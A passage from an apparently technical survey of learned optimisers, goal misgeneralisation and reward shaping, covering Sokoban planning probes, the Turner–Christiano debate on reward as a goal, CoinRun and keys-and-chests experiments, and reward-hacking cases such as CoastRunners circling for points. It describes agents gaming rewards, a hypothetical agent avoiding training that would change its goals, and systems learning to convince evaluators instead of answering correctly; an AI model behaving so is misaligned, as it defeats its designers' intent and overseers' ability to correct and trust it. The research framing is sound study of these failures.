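| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random edits also worked, and their success varied widely between probes, so the box result for the first layer is only modest evidence. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses these numbers to choose its route. Also, over the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could read its plans well.

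Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on standard hard levels. Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them that did not obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time. When the researchers stopped interfering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

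### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1. Most of these detours began within the first five steps of a level, before the agent had committed to a push. A four-step circle incurs a penalty of 0.4, and finishing gives a reward of 10. If we ignore discounting and the smaller rewards, the circle increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

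Several experiments support the idea that the agent gains computing time by moving in circles. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, and they improved faster during circles than during other steps. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with waiting, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

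They also retrained agents with a "do nothing" action that was penalised less than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often agents stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Retraining tests like this can show that a behaviour arises because it is useful. Some circles were probably accidental, because plans did not always improve faster during them. The agents' readiness to stand still instead is evidence against circling being a goal in itself.

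### From a plan to a search

Evidence that a network forms a plan is weaker evidence of optimisation than evidence that it searches among plans. Taufeeque and colleagues initially concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They could not find where the network represented a value for each plan. Extra thinking time also did not help the network more on levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

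Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked more closely at the same network and reached a different conclusion. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. They found 59 *path channels*, which mark where a box or the agent will move and in which direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

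By reading the network's weights, they worked out how it builds a plan:

1. It marks short pieces of path beside boxes and targets.
2. Further weights extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. Where two paths compete, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually wins.

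In one level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the weights through which the routes suppressed each other, and both routes stayed active. In another test, they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different seeds.

Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. The evidence for search is strong, because the network builds competing pieces of plan, discards bad ones and selects among the rest. It is more debatable whether the network explicitly represents an objective, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, and nobody has found a separate calculation that rates complete plans. Whether the network counts as an optimiser depends on how strictly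 we read "explicitly represented", and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimiser" had no general, precise definition.

The agent's preference for short routes is especially relevant to steady rotors. The path channels do not take length into account, even though the reward penalises every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the pieces of path grow a few squares at a time, so a short route connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Even a quantity that the reward measures directly can therefore shape behaviour without being part of how the network scores plans, so a regularity that no reward term measures is even weaker evidence of a goal.

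### How far the Sokoban results reach

These results come mainly from one game and one family of networks. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Unlike holding a drone in place, Sokoban rewards looking ahead unusually well and has a board that matches the grid of numbers inside a DRC network, which makes plans easier to store and to find.

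*Looped Actor* (2026) cautiously describes these agents as showing "signatures of emergent planning". *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) lists a DRC agent that solved 91.3% of standard test levels after 50 million training steps, and one that solved 99.3% after two billion. Another recurrent network reached 92.7% after 50 million steps, but that score does not show whether it plans in the same way without an examination of the network's internals.

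A follow-up by Du and Chung (2026), *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could make the same discoveries. They gave a group of language-model agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it planned. The agents had no access to the internet or the original results. Du and Chung had divided the earlier paper into 11 findings, and over three runs the agents' reports recovered an average of 75.8% of them. The agents did best at finding suitable probes and worse at changing the player's behaviour, and they missed that it planned from both ends.

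This is weak evidence as an independent replication. Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers, and the original had been public for about 18 months, so it may have been in the language models' training data. The failure to find two-way planning is also weak evidence against such planning, because the 2025 analysis traced it in the weights.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a network that pursues an objective should not be assumed to pursue reward, even though training increases reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition concerns choices, so such an agent need not contain a search or any explicit representation of reward.

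His argument begins with what reward does during training. In the policy-gradient methods he has in mind, reward determines which actions become more likely, and it enters the training-step formula given earlier only through the advantage. The corridor robot does not have to observe or represent its reward for training to strengthen the pick-up. Turner describes reward as chiselling patterns of computation into the network.

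How reward changes a network depends on what the network is already computing. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens those computations. If the room has blue walls, few people would expect the robot to start pursuing blue walls, even though they are present at every reward. Turner asks why we should expect the robot to pursue the reward signal in particular.

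Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for getting reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish being in the bin. Evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes, yet people do not make that their overriding aim. Some theorems guarantee a policy with the highest possible return, but only if the agent explores far more than a real one could. For example, a robot that never presses its own button receives no reinforcement for pressing it.

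The most ambitious step concerns agents that can foresee their own training. A robot that already pursues tidy rooms might predict that pressing the button would change its goals and make it stop tidying. That would give it a reason not to press the button. This step assumes that a stable goal forms before the robot learns to pursue reward, which is the point in dispute.

Turner allows that agents may acquire a weaker interest in reward, and that training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen reward-directed thinking because the tasks have reward in common. He had not analysed how pretraining a language model affects his argument. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes agents designed to plan with a learned prediction of reward. Jacob Cannell had argued in the comments that such an agent would choose whatever it predicted would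 earn more reward.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the main opposing argument in the same discussion. If an agent understands the world well enough, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour that policy. Lukas Finnveden added that reward almost always differs slightly from any other target. For example, an agent that learns from human ratings can usually get slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like.

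Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might become attached to the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and might then avoid experiences that would change that attachment. Other features of training could also outweigh a small difference in reward. Christiano thought that incomplete exploration would protect the task goal only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

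How often the mismatch occurs matters here. Suppose the rater cannot see under the sofa, and that in one episode in 100 a robot working for the rating earns 1 more than a robot that really tidies. The average advantage is 0.01, which takes roughly 10,000 episodes to detect at the noise level assumed earlier. If the mismatch occurred in one episode in ten, 100 episodes would be enough. The pressure towards reward that Christiano and Finnveden describe is therefore real, but when mismatches are rare, early goals have time to form. It is harder to say whether they would survive a long training run.

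Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, objected that it already contained the basic point of Turner's essay. The paper does separate the objective used in training from the one a network learns, but Turner goes further and denies that a reward function is best understood as an objective.

The Sokoban player gives Turner's side some support. It learned by a policy-gradient method, and the numbers it uses to select its path leave out part of the reward. But the network must contain some information about reward, because training requires it to have an output that predicts return. More importantly, the player has no information about how its score is calculated and cannot earn the main rewards without moving boxes, whereas Christiano's argument concerns agents that understand how they are scored. A direct test would let such an agent choose between finishing the task without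 reward and collecting the reward without finishing the task.

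## Proxy objectives that training does not expose

A learned optimiser could score well throughout training while pursuing something other than the return. Hubinger and colleagues call this *proxy alignment* when the learned objective is a proxy that increases with the base objective during training. They illustrate two simple forms with a cleaning robot.

In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the learned objective directly increases the base objective. Suppose a robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

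In *instrumental alignment*, raising the base objective causes the learned objective to rise, so the agent pursues the base objective as a means to the learned one. For example, a robot trained to clean floors might maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The easiest dust to get in training is on the floor, but in someone's home the robot may discover that the soil in a potted plant fills the vacuum cleaner faster.

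### A controller that pursues steady rotors

Both forms could occur in flight. A controller for the 1 kg quadrotor could have steady rotor speeds as a goal in itself and keep all four rotors at the hover speed of 495 rad/s. If the craft is level and the air is still, this also holds its position, so the controller earns the position reward as a side effect.

In the instrumental version, the target point is the calmest spot in the training room and the air is rough near the walls, so the controller can keep its rotors steadiest by staying at the target. If someone moves the target next to a wall, the controller will stay in the calm middle of the room.

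The gust test described earlier would expose such a controller. If a downdraught pushes the craft down with 2 N, total thrust must rise from 9.81 to 11.81 N to hold its height, which takes rotor speeds of about 543 rad/s. A controller that keeps the rotors at 495 rad/s lets the craft accelerate downwards at 2 m/s², so it drops a metre in the first second if the push stays constant.

An emergency landing requires larger changes in rotor speed. When the rotor of the helicopter described earlier slows to 70% of its normal speed, the blades give up about 153,000 joules, which equals the helicopter's kinetic energy at 15 m/s. If the controller maintained rotor speed until touchdown, the helicopter would hit the ground with that energy still in the blades.

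Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training produces such a proxy because it saves computation. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later. Wanting to avoid pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Similarly, a network that receives rotor speeds as an input can track them more easily than the eventual effect of each command on position.

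### From good behaviour to good goals

People who see an agent do useful things without instructions may conclude that it has learned what they want. Their reasoning has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The agent regularly does something we want that no reward term measures.
2. It would do this only if it had learned to pursue what we want.
3. Therefore, it has learned to pursue what we want.
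4. A competent agent that pursues what we want will keep doing so in new conditions.
5. Therefore, this agent will behave well in new conditions.

We can check the first premise by reading the reward function and watching the agent, and the fourth is reasonable. The second fails. An agent may have no goal in any strong sense, like the thermostat that held a rotor at its target speed. Even if it has one, several goals may predict the same behaviour. The evidence changes the odds between two goals as follows:

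odds after watching = odds before watching × (probability of the behaviour under goal A ÷ probability under goal B)

When both goals predict exactly the same actions in every training situation, the likelihood ratio equals 1, so more training footage would not change the odds between them.

If a good behaviour helped the agent earn reward, the return reinforced it even though no reward term measures it, just as the door reward reinforced the corridor robot's fetching of the key. The lack of a reward term therefore doesn't show that the agent has good intentions, although it can seem to.

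In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An optimiser that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. Someone who studied the timing of the reward could tell that it came from the lamp, but training selects the network on its behaviour, which is the same in both cases, so it does not select between the two objectives.

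*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this ambiguity. Two goals can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour in training, yet in some altered version of the environment, every policy that is best for one performs very badly on the other.

The best reply is that real training is seldom so narrow. A quadrotor that trains in gusts, with different loads and failing motors, will meet many situations in which staying steady and flying well require different actions. Suppose a controller that seeks steadiness would hold its position in only one gust in ten, by luck, while one that seeks to hold position always would. If the craft holds its position through three independent gusts, the odds shift by a factor of 1,000 towards the position goal. Simplicity may also help, because "hold position" is a simpler rule than "hold position on Tuesdays and otherwise drift",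 and a network that learns the simpler rule will generalise as its designers hope.

This reply only partly repairs the second premise. Variety in training removes only the coincidences that designers think to vary, and simplicity favours the intended goal only when no proxy is simpler. A proxy such as "keep the rotors steady" is also simple. Experiments are needed to determine how much variety is enough and which goals are simple for networks to learn.

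### A wrong goal, a flawed reward and a lost skill

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first of these experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task.

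Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit objective, so both can apply to a network that does no searching. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the earlier definition makes goal-directedness precise but doesn't state how low "low reward" has to be.

A flawed reward can cause a similar-looking failure, in which the agent scores highly but the result is bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

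Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed every episode. A partner bot that knew the order was often present during training, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The reward was correct, since it was positive for the right next sphere and negative for a wrong one.

- **Goal misgeneralisation.** When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and collected penalty after penalty. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.
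- **Loss of competence.** When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

In both tests the agent scored badly on the reward it was trained with, so the score alone was not enough to tell which failure had occurred. The failures differ in whether the behaviour still accomplishes something. Langosco and colleagues tried to measure this by constructing paths through a small grid. They compared how well each path fitted an agent heading for some square with how well it fitted an agent reacting by a fixed rule. Paths to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while the wandering path of a lost agent had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

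A competent agent with a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. The sphere agent would usually have scored 0 or 1 by doing nothing or acting at random, well above what it got by following the bad guide. The usual fixes may also make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better world model will make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

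### Coins, cheese and keys

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, avoids monsters and other hazards, and earns the only reward by taking a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun and of three maze games, then changed one feature of each game.

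| Task | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in any reachable place | Ran to the right-hand end, often past the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with two objects | A yellow line, anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials |
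| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

The maze with two objects shows ambiguity more than error, because rewarding the agent for reaching a yellow line doesn't specify whether colour or shape matters. In the other three tasks, the reward clearly defines what counts as success.

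*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives exact rates for a similar agent. Across 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A scripted policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.50% of the time by running into it. The trained agent's extra 3.6 percentage points could come from avoiding hazards rather than seeking the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

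Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and found that the agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than their baseline for a policy that ignores it, so the agent may have been slightly attracted to coins. In both studies, the success rate meant little without a comparison with an agent that could not be seeking the coin.

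It is also unclear whether a network has a single goal. The CoinRun agents had two outputs, the policy and a *critic*, which estimated the return from the current state. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. In levels modified so that the agent could pass through the end wall, it reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned something like "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall".

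The keys-and-chests result is closest to the corridor robot. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up one key, so collecting keys was unrewarded but necessary during training. When keys became plentiful, half of them were useless, yet the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

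Langosco and colleagues say they did not show that their agents search internally. A fixed habit of approaching anything that looks like a key would also explain why the agents collected keys. If the agents did search internally, and so were learned optimisers, their behaviour would resemble side-effect alignment, since collecting keys led to opened chests.

### Failures that appear only with time

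Some proxies stop matching the intended goal even though nobody has changed the environment. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but each destroyed one monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples.

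The failure was partial, since the agent collected somewhat fewer shields once the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free periods, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

In another grid world, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. The agent kept learning throughout. At first it was so unskilled that chopping more was always better. Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. Training did expose the proxy here, but only after the agent had depleted the forest. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest could not recover.

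Shah and colleagues also found a case in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that had no reward training for the task. The prompt contained ten worked examples, and in each one the model had to ask for the values of two unknown variables. When the next problem was 6 + 2, Gopher asked for the value of 6.

Researchers constructed many of these cases deliberately, and Shah and colleagues caution that the cases provide little evidence of how often goals misgeneralise in practice. The sphere agent is stronger evidence because its developers were not trying to produce the failure.

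### How rare the revealing cases can be

How well agents learn to go for the coin depends on how much its position varies in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) had reported this result before the paper's final version, and a commenter there read the graph as showing that the failure rate fell to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as more coins were moved, and suggested that they had learned to attempt something harder than running right but had not become good at it. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere in a test level.

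Agents in the maze with cheese needed more varied training than these results suggested. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three grid worlds like those above and tested a wider range of proportions of *distinguishing* levels, in which pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward. With ordinary training, agents kept the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore specific to that game.

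Their first theorem shows why training may not rule out the proxy when distinguishing levels are rare. It assumes that returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere.

In the flight example, suppose gusts occur in 1% of training flights. The steadiness-seeking controller scores 0.2 in a gust and the best controller scores 0.9, but they score equally in still air. The steadiness-seeking controller's average return is therefore only 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 below the best, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best return cannot rule it out. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, and whether it happens depends on which policies training tends to find.

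As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the best achievable return minus the return it gets. The steadiness-seeking controller has a regret of 0 in still air and 0.7 in a gust, so this method would train it in gusts until it learned to handle them. The method would not select a hurricane that no controller can survive, because the best achievable return there is also low. Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return for any mix of the available levels.

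Practical versions of the method fell short of the theorem's guarantee but mostly did better than ordinary training. In the maze with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible version, given the exact best achievable return, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When it estimated the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the method probably underestimated how much return they were missing.

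The method also needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. A designer who has thought of gusts can meet both conditions. Shah and colleagues worry more about features that stay constant throughout training and that nobody notices. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learned to book restaurants when it should have learned to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers.

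### Predicting which goal an agent learns

When training is ambiguous, the network's biases determine which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. Brown and Young tested more systematically which features matter in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 12 with a single goal object and 96 with one goal followed by another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

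The agents chose between pairs of objects fairly consistently, although their training did not specify which to choose. Single scores for each object, similar to chess ratings, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairings not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The shapes, colours and mazes differed, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature matters more.

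Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the total reaches a set level, and leaves other features alone. Suppose the level is 6, all values start at 0, and colour and shape learn equally fast:

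- Training on a red cross gives red 3 and cross 3.
- Further training on a red ring starts from a total of 3, because red already has value. The missing 3 is shared equally, giving red 4.5 and ring 1.5.
- The red ring is now worth 6, but the red cross is worth 4.5 + 3 = 7.5.

In this idealised case, the agent would choose the red cross about 82% of the time when it reached either object, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring. No crosses appeared in the second stage, so nothing lowered their value. A quadrotor that trained first in still air and later in mild gusts might similarly keep a preference for steady rotors, although results from mazes are weak evidence about flight.

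In the full model, agents can learn features at different rates, and the features can affect one another. After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent from a single random seed.

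### Detecting a wrong goal

If a proxy objective fits an agent's training behaviour perfectly, that behaviour can't expose it, so researchers have to read the policy, test it outside the training environment, or ask someone which goal they meant. Reading is easiest when the policy is small. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies, which people can follow check by check to an action. One such policy reliably crossed a grid with lava to reach a fixed goal. Its tree showed that it had learned only enough to solve that layout, not how to head for the goal in general. The policy solved randomised layouts after it was retrained on them.

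Armstrong and colleagues tested a method for asking a person which reward was intended. It compared unlabelled images from the altered CoinRun levels with the original training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The person would then choose between them by picking one of two pictures. With the coin reward selected and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. When it pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, it got the coin in 65.42%. The result is harder to check because the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked.

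A filter on proposed targets may help agents that plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned estimator to reject targets that the agent wrongly treats as reachable. The filter would stop an agent from chasing the picture of a key in its inventory, but not from collecting a real key that it doesn't need.

Evidence from larger agents is harder to interpret. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with the finding that further training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave across many others. The resemblance is loose because some of that training uses examples of harmful advice, so the feedback is bad from the start, whereas the coin reward was correct.

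Developers can also score an agent's intermediate steps, not just its final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematical reasoning. That evidence supports checking individual steps, but does not show that step scoring detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In keys and chests, every move towards a surplus key was legal and competent, so a check on the quality of each move could have passed them all.

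## What happens when the useful behaviour is itself rewarded

In the keys-and-chests game, the agents learned to collect keys they didn't need even though the reward was correct. A designer can cause the same problem directly by adding a reward for keys. The designer may reasonably want one, because a robot that gets no reward until it goes through the door may take a very long time to do so by chance.

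Suppose the corridor's designer adds a reward of 0.2 for each pick-up, the robot can also put the key down, and episodes have no time limit. From square 1, picking up the key and heading for the door now has a return of 0.2 + 0.531, or about 0.73. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the key forever has a return of 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 1.05, so the best policy never goes to the door. Holding the key was previously an *instrumental* goal, valuable only as a means of opening the door. The added reward makes it a *terminal* goal, valuable for its own sake.

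### A drone that earns more by hovering than by landing

The same thing can happen in flight. A drone starts just above its landing pad and earns 10 for landing, which ends the episode. The designer wants gentle landings, so the drone also earns 0.1 for each second of slow, stable flight near the pad. A gentle landing takes five seconds and earns

5 × 0.1 + 10 = 10.5

If the drone hovers until the episode ends after T seconds, it earns 0.1 × T. Landing at once earns 10.5, so hovering to the end earns more in any episode longer than 105 seconds. In a 200-second episode, hovering earns 20, almost twice as much as landing at once.

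Shorter episodes don't fully solve the problem. If the drone can observe the time remaining, its best policy is to hover until the last five seconds and then land. In a 60-second episode, this policy earns a reward of 16, and the drone still wastes most of its battery hovering above the pad.

The threshold is lower early in training, when landings often fail. Suppose the drone lands 30% of the time and otherwise crashes, which ends the episode without the bonus. An attempt is then worth 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, so hovering is better in any episode longer than 35 seconds. Training would make attempts rarer, and the drone might never get enough practice to land reliably.

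Discounting can make landing worthwhile again, but only if it is strong enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, landing at once is worth 10.10 and hovering forever is worth 10.00. With a factor of 0.995, landing at once is worth 10.30, and hovering is worth more in episodes longer than about 144 seconds. Designers usually choose the discount factor for other reasons, but here a change of 0.005 determines whether the drone lands. They could instead raise the landing bonus to 100, but without discounting, hovering would still earn more in episodes longer than 1,005 seconds.

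### Shaping terms that cancel out

*Reward shaping*, a term from animal training, means adding rewards for intermediate steps or for how a task is done. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards small steps, such as going into the closet, and gradually changes what earns a reward. A fixed reward function keeps rewarding the early steps even after those rewards are no longer needed.

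Randløv and Alstrøm reported an early failure in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such failures. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to each state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

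F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total of these added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, the potentials of the states between the first and the last cancel. If the potential is zero once an episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Either way, the sum depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

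This gives the theorem that a policy is optimal with the added terms if and only if it is optimal without them. Klassen (2016) notes in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that the advantage of each action stays the same, so the gap between the best return with a behaviour and the best return without it doesn't change either. If a potential-based term rewarded holding the key, holding it would no longer count as secondary, but it would be as necessary as before.

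Ng and colleagues also proved that an added term without this form changes the best policy in some environments, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment.

The hovering reward does not have this form. Without discounting, a potential-based term for staying in the same state is Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, whereas the drone receives 0.1 per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a potential of −10 while hovering would give the same reward, (0.99 − 1) × (−10) = 0.1 per second. But a potential-based term would also give the drone an extra 0 − (−10) = 10 when it landed, to make up for the hovering rewards it gave up, and the designer's term does not.

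In Klassen's simplified bicycle example, the same fault lets the agent gain reward by going back and forth. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step towards the goal adds an extra 3. A step forwards and a step back therefore give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the extra 3 instead comes from a potential that rises along the road, the agent loses it again when it rides back, and the same two steps give −2.

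A potential can still speed up learning, because the agent gets feedback long before it reaches the goal. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, picking up the key would then add 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.531 = 0, while walking away from it would add 0.9 × 0.478 − 0.531, or about −0.10, so the robot would be penalised immediately for its mistake. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues based it on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

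The guarantee covers only which policies are best, not which policy limited training will find. A poor potential can slow learning, and even a good one doesn't fix faults in the original reward.

### Two games in which points replaced the task

Two of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected involve intermediate rewards that an agent could earn again and again.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

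The other account concerns battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controlled each unit in an army. The agents earned reward for reducing enemy units' health or shields. One type of enemy, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design the task, recalled that the agents would let these shields recover and then damage them again, although they could have destroyed the units.

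Damage is a reasonable measure of progress in a battle as long as it is permanent. A potential-based version of the reward would use the current total damage on enemy units as the potential. Without discounting, the agents would then lose reward as the shields recovered, so repeating the attack would gain them nothing. The designers could also have rewarded only damage to health, but either solution would have required them to notice that shields grow back.

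### When people reward progress

These designers wrote their rewards by hand, but many systems learn a reward function from people's choices, and people tend to approve of progress. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much harm this can do. They model the flawed reward as a mixture:

flawed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Value here means the expected future reward under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's long-run average. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much value is confused with reward in the flawed reward. Adding a constant to the flawed reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

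Their example has three states:

- **The common state** gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- **The instrumental goal** comes next and gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- **The terminal goal** gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always moves on gets an average true reward of 0.97 per step, the best possible, while one that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1, the worst possible.

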